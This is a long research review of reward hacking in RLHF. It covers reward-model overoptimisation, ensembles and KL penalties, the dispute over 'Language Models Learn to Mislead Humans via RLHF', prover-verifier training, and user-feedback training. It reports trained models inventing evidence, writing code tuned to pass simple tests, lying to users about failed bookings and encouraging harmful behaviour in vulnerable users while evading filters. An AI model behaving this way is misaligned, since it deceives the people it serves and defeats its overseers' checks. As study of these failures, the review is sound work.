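Ordinary random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because it makes gains smaller without reversing them. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart. Suppose the true quality of answers and the proxy's error are independent, each following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Of 16 answers, the one with the highest proxy score then scores about 2.5 on average, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. Its quality is half its score on average, but choosing from more answers still increases the expected quality.

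They attribute most of the reversal to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, a proxy may learn that length is always good. Optimisation then produces answers so long that the rule no longer holds.

A policy might also deliberately manipulate the proxy. The team did not expect this of their models, but warned that their curves might not hold for models that could do it. That is a reason to be cautious about applying results from GPT-3-era models to the much more capable models of 2026.

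### How data and model size change the peak

With larger proxy reward models, the policy could be optimised further before its gold score peaked, and the peak was higher. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit the results using the same a for every proxy size, while b fell steadily as the proxy grew. Small changes in b have large effects. In the example above, lowering b from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from a distance of 7.4 to 10.3 and raises its height from 1.48 to 1.86.

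With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, though the team found no simple formula for the effect. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. There was no sign that a more capable policy exploits a flawed reward faster, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

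Developers can also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model during training, as Christiano and colleagues did with their game-playing agents. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances covered in each round add up to d, dividing the training into k rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·ln k. Gao and colleagues derived this from their curve but did not test it.

### A perfect copy of a fallible rater

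In this experiment the gold model's scores are correct by definition, so a proxy is wrong only where it differs from them. OpenAI's argument about RLHF concerns raters who themselves fail to recognise good answers.

One of Gao and colleagues' sample prompts, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the difference. They list the answers that a small proxy selected from batches of various sizes.

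| Batch size | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | **0.55** |

The experiment can measure the failure in the answer "tornado" because the proxy model scores it highly and the gold model does not. The usual answer to the riddle is "sponge", but the gold model scores "pothole" higher, so the experiment records an improvement.

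Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their setting leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, including cases where raters choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. The gold model was trained on judgements from InstructGPT's raters and may well share their blind spots, but the experiment would count the resulting errors as correct judgements.

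Suppose the raters in the earlier best-of-n example prefer the polished errors to right answers. The scores of 0, 1 and 2 would then copy human approval perfectly. A developer who used approval as the gold standard would see it rise from 0.62 to 1.92 with no peak and would find no overoptimisation, even though the share of right answers would fall to 8%.

More comparisons and larger reward models make the proxy match human approval more closely, but they don't reduce the gap between approval and the true reward. Gao and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence for the last step in OpenAI's argument, that optimisation exploits faults in a reward model, but they don't show how often those faults come from the raters.

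### KL penalties

The usual defence against overoptimisation is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that it worked much like stopping training early. For any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They show that whether a KL penalty can guarantee a good outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. The probability of an error falls at least exponentially with its size in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, but more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, where very large errors are rare but not vanishingly so.

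The proof rests on a policy that behaves almost exactly like the starting model but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous error in its favour. Suppose the policy gives answers scoring above t with a frequency of 1/t. Those answers add at least one point to the average score, whatever t is. The cost in KL divergence depends on how often the starting model gave such answers:

| Score above | New frequency | KL cost, heavy tail (1/t³) | KL cost, light tail (e^−t) |
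|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | **0.002** | 1.00 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can gain the same point of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence by using rarer and more extreme answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that the proxy reward can then grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Since nearly all the answers are unchanged, the true reward is no better than at the start. They note that training may not find such a policy, and that capping the reward would prevent this failure.

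They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a normal distribution. The team also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, but these were so improbable that a policy would incur a large KL penalty for a tiny gain. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too. The search covered only a small part of all possible texts, and newer reward models may differ.

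Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, loosening the penalty can make the true reward arbitrarily high. By that result, the gold score should not have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think it probably fell because errors depend on the kind of answer.

In one example, the dependence of the proxy's error on true quality is enough to cancel the benefit of optimisation. True quality follows a normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad answers, but makes large errors in both directions about mediocre ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to mediocre answers whose scores are far too high. Selecting hard for the score therefore returns average quality to its level before selection.

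Errors that raters miss are likely to have this kind of dependence, because they favour answers with particular features, such as a confident tone. They need not be extreme either. In the best-of-n example, the polished error scores only one point more than a right answer, so an upper limit on the reward would have to be very tight to remove its advantage. Applying the exact solution for a KL penalty to the same three kinds of answer gives these results:

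| Penalty strength (β) | Right answers | Polished errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 4% |
| 0.5 | **83%** | 10% |
| 0.25 | 52% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 71% |

A well-chosen penalty helps here, since 83% is much better than the 60% at the start. But to choose it, the developer has to know which answers are right. If the developer relies on raters who prefer polished wrong answers, the last row will look best.

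### Ensembles of reward models

Another defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose all five models in an ensemble give a right answer a 1. If one model mistakenly gives a wrong answer a 4 and the others give it a 0, the wrong answer averages 0.8 and the right answer wins. If all five give the wrong answer a 2, it wins whether the developer takes the average, the median or the lowest score. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement makes no difference, because the models agree.

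Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles with human preference data. They used Reddit summaries, conversations with an assistant, and a third task in which a model checked whether a source text supported its summary. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed. They then made five reward models from each, again changing only the seed.

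The reward models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. They disagreed much more about answers from a policy optimised against one of them, particularly when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. The faults that a policy exploits can therefore vary with the random seed, and an ensemble can average out faults that vary in this way.

Ensembles of reward models improved results. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the starting policy's 85.3% of the time when a single model made the selection, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining made it, and 90% when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately. Under reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was also least common with separately pretrained ensembles.

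But Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in the policies' answers that ensembles did not prevent, because all the members rewarded them:

- The assistant wrote many more answers in the form of a list.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries copied longer passages from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy left out more of the numbers.

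Not all of these tendencies come from the raters. Only about 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were in list format, and the share was roughly the same among preferred and rejected answers. After training, about 50% of the model's answers were lists. Since the raters had shown no preference for lists, the reward models must have made the same error in generalising from their choices. For the Reddit summaries, raters did slightly prefer longer ones and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences.

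An ensemble can therefore miss some reward-model errors even when the raters made no mistakes. It helps even less with the raters' own mistakes, because every member learns from the same comparisons. If most raters prefer the unsafe "/safedir" function, five reward models that accurately predict the raters' preferences will all score it higher.

The same weakness affects evaluation. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as a judge, but it had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles. When they instead used Google's PaLM 2, which had not seen that data, they found more reward hacking under reinforcement learning.

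Researchers have since developed more varied ensembles that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes reward models that share most of their parameters, some that average the parameters of several models, and some that send each prompt to specialised parts of one network. All of these can reduce errors that differ between models, but correcting mistakes that the raters share would require a different source of information.

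### Which of the 2022 findings have held

The true reward can rise and then fall even when the labels come from people instead of a gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues observed this with human comparisons, although they used other models to judge the final answers.

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimisation in methods of this type as well. The paper measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to one written by a person. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a simple quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

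Policies with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the results but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Evidently, training can still exploit other biases after a known one is removed.

The benefit of more data has also held up, and there is now a formula for it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy.

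This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by only 41%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues also derived the formula from a simplified mathematical model. In that model, the largest useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Training a policy past that point brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation.

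There is less new evidence on reward model size. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, separately pretrained ensembles overoptimised only when their members were of the smallest size, which fits the 2022 result. However, larger reward models from different pretraining runs still scored each other's top-rated answers differently. None of these later experiments retested the finding that larger policies do not overoptimise more. In direct preference methods, the policy's size also limits how well it can learn the preferences, so the effect of policy size is a different question.

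Aouad and colleagues repeated some of their tests with mistakes in the labels, and the same pattern held with a third of the labels reversed. But they generated the mistakes with the Bradley–Terry formula, which always makes the better answer more likely to win, so the tests did not cover errors that most raters miss. They left tests with real human preferences, and with policies trained on them, to future work.

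## Whether RLHF training makes errors harder to spot

Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people, so their simulation cannot show whether people find a model's errors more convincing after training. To test that, researchers have to show people the same model's answers from before and after training, on questions whose correct answers are known. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this with reading questions and programming problems in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People accepted a much larger share of the models' wrong answers after training than before, although the models were hardly more accurate.

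Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training setup produced much of this effect. The dispute matters because the experiment used real people to test the last step in OpenAI's argument, that a model learns to look right instead of being right.

### Reading questions and programming problems

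For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. They reduced each question to two answers, the right one and the most popular wrong one, and the language model had to pick one and argue for it. For the programming task, they used APPS, a benchmark of algorithm problems. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

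Both language models had about 7 billion parameters: Meta's Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. The team first trained each model to imitate example answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise one of three proxy rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model, trained on about 8,500 human judgements of answers and their supporting arguments.
- Also for reading, a general reward model, trained on about 38,700 preference comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
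- For programming, a simple rule that gave a reward if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

The team used the programming rule in place of human approval because they had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checking a program wrote 2.4 simple tests on average. The two-test rule correlated at 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators. Actual correctness correlated at 0.49 with those verdicts, so the rule was a better predictor of what people would approve.

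The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers from the freelance platform Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The programming evaluators were ten students with Python experience. All had passed a trial round that screened out inaccurate or careless candidates. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts, did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after RLHF, and never judged the same question twice.

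A passage of 5,000 tokens has perhaps 3,700 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. In three minutes, the evaluators could only look for the relevant part, so they depended heavily on the model's argument.

### More approval without more accuracy

The team sampled 250 questions for each task. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but the evaluators' verdicts did:

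| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → **65.1%** | 46.7% → **70.2%** | 29.6% → **47.9%** |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase is not due to the trained model failing on different questions. Judging by the team's description of its sampling, each rate is based on about 100 questions. If each answer received one verdict, the difference between two such rates would have a standard error of about seven percentage points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

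With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than tossing a coin. Approval rose by only six percentage points, while wrong verdicts rose by almost 16. Since correctness barely changed, evaluators must also have rejected more of the right answers. If half the answers were right both before and after training, acceptance of right answers fell by about ten percentage points. In this setting, training therefore seems to have made right answers less convincing and wrong answers more convincing.

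Wen and colleagues checked whether a few easily misled evaluators had produced the result. In the reading task, error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general reward. In programming, they rose for 90%. A statistical test across evaluators gave p-values of 0.003 for both reading settings and 0.049 for programming, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A marginal result is not surprising with only ten programming evaluators.

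Evaluators got worse even though they tried at least as hard after the model's RLHF training as before. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions in both cases. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

### Convincing arguments and programs that pass simple tests

The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but its inventions became more convincing. In one example, the question was what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals, which are free to read. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer with a loose argument about costs. After training, it invented quotations with precise figures for economic benefits in Britain, the United States and Australia. The evaluator agreed, citing the statistics.

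The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained version stuck to its choice, and its faulty reasoning about causes was harder to see. It also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so an evaluator who checked the quotation would find it in the text.

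In programming, incorrect programs the model wrote before RLHF typically failed the evaluator's first test, while those it wrote after RLHF could pass all three to five tests the evaluator wrote. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but was easier to reject. As with the "/safedir" function, running the obvious tests made the evaluator more confident in faulty code.

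The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which split a program into named parts, and more tangled branches and loops. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their tests, and the training had rewarded passing simple tests. The trained model also avoided some mistakes that programmers usually look for. One problem asked whether a cinema cashier could give change to everyone in a queue. The program written before training looked back at the two previous customers without checking that there were two, and an evaluator spotted this. The program written after training was also wrong, but it had no such obvious fault and passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

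Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. This kind of detector had ranked a flawed program above a sound one more than 99% of the time on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code. It did little better than guessing on the models from this experiment. Catching deliberately planted faults is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch errors that arise as a by-product of training.

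### A reward model that never saw the story

In a 2025 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Wen and colleagues described their training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Much of the paper's importance depends on that description, because earlier experiments had prompted or trained models to mislead people. Sharma and colleagues, for example, told a model to write deceptive replies.

Chandna and colleagues, who had planned to build on the published code, repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model and again found that the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the released version from before reinforcement learning answered B to 88.5% of questions. A model that always gives the same letter can be right about half the time without reading anything.

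The reason was in the code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy. Llama 2 can take in 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but not that much. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the questions. GPT-4o judged that they did not for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions, according to the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. It was a reasonable judge, since it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories. But the test was strict, and a shortened story that didn't settle a question might still have offered a hint.

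The reward models were given even less information. During reinforcement learning, both received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story. The task-specific model was not trained on the stories either, so it could learn which arguments sounded right but could not check them. In terms of the detection model, this reward model detected none of the flaws, so the answer that sounded more convincing would score higher.

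In most cases, then, the policy could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it. Training could raise the reward by making arguments more persuasive, but hardly at all by making answers more accurate. It is therefore much less surprising that approval rose without an increase in correctness.

The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which affected 30% to 35% of them by Chandna and colleagues' two estimates. It also limited programs to the same length, which might have pushed the model towards dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues still said they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the programming result.

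### Repeating the experiment with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, making three changes. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. They replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer and the reward model was given information about which quotations really came from the story. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories and a reward model without access to the story.

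| Reading experiment, general reward | Story | Accuracy during training | Proxy reward up, accuracy down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, Llama 2 | Cut | About 52% → 50% | Yes |
| Chandna and colleagues, Llama 2 | Cut | Slight fall | Yes |
| Chandna and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | Cut | Stayed close to chance | No |
| Chandna and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | Full | 49% → **72%** | No |

With the full story, training against a reward model learned from ordinary human preferences made the policy much more accurate. The original experiment had suggested that such training makes a policy more persuasive and does almost nothing else. This result is strong evidence that the missing text caused the lack of progress.

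Some of the gain may come from the model learning to give complete answers. An appendix to the critique reports that accuracy rose from 36% to 70%. Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so a score of 36% suggests that many early responses contained no usable answer. Chandna and colleagues report that responses were often incomplete early in training, while the model was learning the format. The final accuracy of 70% to 72% is still well above chance.

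The third row of the table is harder to interpret. Chandna and colleagues conclude that missing text caused all of the reward hacking in the setting they examined. But when they left the text out of their new setup too, the hacking did not return, so missing text alone was not enough to cause it. The new model or the new prompts must also have made a difference, but the researchers did not test these separately. They argue that the original finding is fragile either way, since it disappears with a different model or slightly more realistic prompts.

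They also counted reward hacking only if accuracy fell while the proxy reward rose, which leaves out cases where accuracy stays near chance. No human evaluators saw the new answers, so the run doesn't show whether the arguments became more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues acknowledge these gaps. They reran only one of the three settings. They left out the task-specific reward, did only small checks on the programming task, and repeated none of the human evaluations. One run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and their academic budget could not cover more.

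### The original authors' defence

In the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because the experiment was meant to imitate flawed human supervision. They considered the misleading behaviour unintended, even though the reward was easy to exploit, because they had not instructed the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They also described intention as a spectrum and accepted that people could disagree about where to draw the line.

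They defended withholding the story from the reward model by arguing that people with little time cannot check every answer against a long text, so a reward model that never sees the text imitates them fairly. Earlier experiments on debate between models had also used judges who could not read the whole story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had help, such as debates between opposing sides and a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. With such a tool in place, a policy cannot gain by inventing quotations, which is one of the tactics the trained model used.

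The time argument also fits the experiment poorly. The human judgements behind the task-specific reward model came from people who had no time limit but couldn't see the story. The evaluators in the final test had the story but only three minutes. These are different ways for supervision to fail, though both are realistic.

Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that the paper never mentions these limits on what the models saw. An appendix table lists the inputs to the task-specific reward model as the question, the options, the chosen answer and the argument, with no passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy did receive a shortened one. A reader could easily have assumed that both models received the passage, and the table doesn't show how much of each story the code cut.

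The original authors said that common training software routinely shortens texts and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones. That may be true, but a company that wanted a model to answer questions about long documents would have an obvious reason to give it the full text.

### What remains of the result

The human measurements are still valid for these particular models. Evaluators saw the full passages, did not know which version they were judging and had a financial incentive to be accurate. The faults in the training code did not affect their judgments. The experiment therefore shows that training against a reward that cannot detect errors can produce errors that people also miss, even when they have more information than the reward model. Evaluators could have used the passages to reject the invented evidence, so this result was not guaranteed.

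The reading results are closer to a worst case than to ordinary RLHF, because the policy rarely has the means to be right and the judge can never tell whether it is. Parts of real training may come close to this. Bai and colleagues' crowd workers, for example, preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. But in most training data, raters can detect at least some errors, so being right also earns a reward. The increases of about 24 points are therefore not a good estimate of the effect of training a chatbot on human preferences.

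The programming result holds up better against the criticism, since most problem descriptions were complete and even the critics doubt that the shortened ones explain most of the effect. But its reward came from a fixed pair of tests instead of preference comparisons, so it is evidence about people's checking habits more than about reward models. A policy rewarded for passing simple tests wrote incorrect programs that passed simple tests, including tests it had not been trained on. Developers who score code with automatic tests face the same risk if their tests are too easy.

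Chandna and colleagues' rerun, for its part, leaves open whether training makes the remaining errors harder to spot. It found fewer errors but did not measure how many of them people would accept. Suppose, purely for illustration, that false positive rates rose as much in their experiment as they did in the original:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in 100 | 50 | 28 |
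| Share that people accept | 47% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 23 | about 20 |

People would then accept slightly fewer errors overall, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim, but they would be much worse at catching the errors that remained. The false positive rate could equally stay the same or fall, because a policy that can consult the story can use its text instead of inventing evidence.

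Neither experiment tests whether the problem grows with capability. Both used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which were small even when released, and compared each model before and after training instead of comparing a weaker model with a stronger one.

### Training on correctness alone

If flawed rewards cause the problem, rewarding only correct answers should avoid it. Wen and colleagues tested this by training the same models on the true reward and showing evaluators answers to 160 of the questions. The models answered more questions correctly, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the proxy rewards. On reading questions, the models' explanations were unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. On programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

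This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the rise in accepted errors. It also slightly complicates the critique. If these runs used the same shortened stories, a correct reward was enough to improve reading accuracy somewhat, so the blind reward model would have contributed more to the errors than the text missing from the policy's prompt.

Training on correctness can also make a model's solutions harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on primary-school maths problems, using a program that checked only the final answer. Accuracy rose, but the written solutions got longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right.

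Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They reliably judged solutions from the starting model, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the model's training. The decline was greatest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where people most need to catch mistakes. No human judgement went into the reward, so rater bias cannot explain why the solutions became harder to check; the reward gave the model no incentive to keep them readable.

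Differences in time and tools may explain why evaluators did better in one experiment and worse in the other. Wen and colleagues' programmers had ten minutes and could run the code, so they could test a program they did not understand. Kirchner and colleagues' contractors had to read a long solution in less than a minute. With more time they might have recovered some of their accuracy, though unclear solutions would still have been hard to follow.

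To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues added a second model, the verifier, and trained it to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. It works much like a reward model, but its training labels come from known answers instead of raters. They then trained the larger model to play two roles. It earned reward in the helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, including the deceptive ones.

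The helpful solutions became more accurate and stayed about as easy for contractors to check as the starting model's. They were less accurate than those of a model trained on correctness alone, a gap the team calls a "legibility tax". The method also needs known answers for training, which developers lack for the hardest tasks.

The early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but as the model got better at fooling the judge, they became mostly sound, with a single flaw such as a sentence turned into the wrong equation. Contractors' accuracy on these solutions fell from round to round, although the team warns that this measurement came from a pilot study with design flaws. The deception was deliberate, unlike in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but the result still supports their assumption that errors optimised to get past an automatic judge can also get past people, even when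 the judge is much smaller than the model it assesses.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model with the verifier's score as its only reward, as in ordinary RLHF. They counted this as a successful attack on the verifier if the model's accuracy fell below 20%. Verifiers with about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power remained vulnerable until the fourth round of retraining. Verifiers ten times bigger resisted every attack the team tried after the first round. Accurate labels were therefore not enough to prevent reward hacking, but a larger verifier already exposed to earlier attacks was much harder to exploit.

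### Training on feedback from users

Companies can also train on feedback from users, which is free to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model might learn from it. The team started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. They repeated the training over several rounds, each time using conversations with the latest version.

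In one scenario, a user asks the model to book a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as though nothing had happened. This resembles Lang and colleagues' example of an agent that hides failed installations, but here the behaviour emerged from training rather than from a calculation.

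In another scenario, simulated users talked about temptations such as drug use. When all of them rewarded encouragement to give in, the model learned to provide it. The team then had only 2% of users reward it, and described those users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the descriptions gave other clues instead of calling the users gullible.

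Even such a small group can affect training. Suppose encouragement raises the rating by one point among the 2% and lowers it by one point among the rest. Encouraging everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96 points, so training would make encouragement less likely. Encouraging only the 2% would raise the average by 0.02 points, a tiny gain that the other users' ratings would not offset.

This targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect with ordinary tests. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training, even when every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. When only 2% of users did so, the trained model scored the same as the starting model. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when those examples made up to three-quarters of the data.

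Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often reduced the bad behaviour. In the booking scenario, however, the model being trained stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. With an imperfect filter, the policy can therefore learn harmful behaviour that the filter fails to recognise.

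The experiment shows what a model will learn if users give such ratings, but not how often real users do. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers, and acknowledge that these ratings don't represent users in general. They repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters and found similar increases in harmful behaviour, so the result is not limited to one small model. They did not run the experiment on real people, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

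Micah Carroll and Marcus Williams, who led this work, and their colleagues cited Wen and colleagues' human study as supporting evidence, and suggested that it probably underestimated what would happen with real users. Carroll later co-wrote the critique of that study. The critique still accepts that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback, but it questions how strong the incentive is when the feedback comes from paid raters.

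There is good reason to expect a difference. A policy usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters on average. A user's messages, however, often reveal what that person believes and wants to hear. The difference is smaller when raters hold the conversations themselves, as they did for Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 2-Chat, because their prompts can reveal the same information.

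## Cases from trained and deployed systems

In most of the training experiments described so far, researchers chose a reward because they suspected it was faulty. Developers have also found reward hacking while trying to build working systems, which shows that it happens outside experiments designed to produce it. These cases are weaker evidence about its causes, because nobody trained a second model that differed only in the suspect reward.

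A rater may approve a bad answer because they missed a fault, or because they saw everything and liked something the developer doesn't want. OpenAI's argument is about missed faults. More time or a critic could help raters find those faults, but wouldn't change what raters like.

### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about 2017 research by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

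This worked because a single camera does not record depth. A point x metres to the right of the lens, y metres above it and z metres in front of it appears in the image at a position proportional to (x/z, y/z). A hand at (0.1, 0.1, 1) and an object at (0.2, 0.2, 2) therefore appear in the same spot, although the object is twice as far away. The hand looks larger than it would beside the object, but a rater can notice this only by knowing how large it should look. Holding a hand somewhere between the camera and the object is also much easier to learn than grasping the object, and raters approved of it just the same.

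The team added thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. OpenAI gives no figures for how often raters misjudged the grasp before or after the change. The raters wanted a grasp and thought they saw one. They missed the error because of the camera's position, not because the robot was especially capable, and the team could fix the problem once it knew about it.

### Summaries that copied the source

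Two years later, OpenAI used human comparisons to train GPT-2, an early language model, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Paid raters chose the best of four summaries, and the team collected 60,000 such choices for its main models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, skipping openings such as greetings.

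| | News articles | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences copied whole | 98% | 71% |
| Accurate summaries before training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries after training | **29 of 30** | **26 of 30** |
| Raters prefer the model's summary to a person's | 84% | 96% |
| Raters prefer the source's first three sentences to a person's summary | 89% | 97% |

The researchers judged the accuracy of the summaries themselves, and by that measure the training succeeded. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but had not mentioned copying. The starting model's summaries were accurate when it happened to copy from the source text, so training reinforced copying.

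OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that raters preferred copied text to human-written summaries, even though the researchers considered the latter accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The researchers concluded that raters wanted to work quickly, and that many followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it".

Unlike the missed errors in OpenAI's 2024 argument, the copied sentences were usually true, so the raters were passing over better summaries rather than accepting false ones. The model still learned a quality that was quick to check instead of one that took effort to judge. The developers noticed only because they had human-written summaries for comparison and read the results themselves. Testing whether raters liked the trained model would not have revealed the problem.

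Part of the problem was quality control. Raters had to return their choices within about 30 minutes so that training could continue, and by the time the labelling company identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the raters only 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

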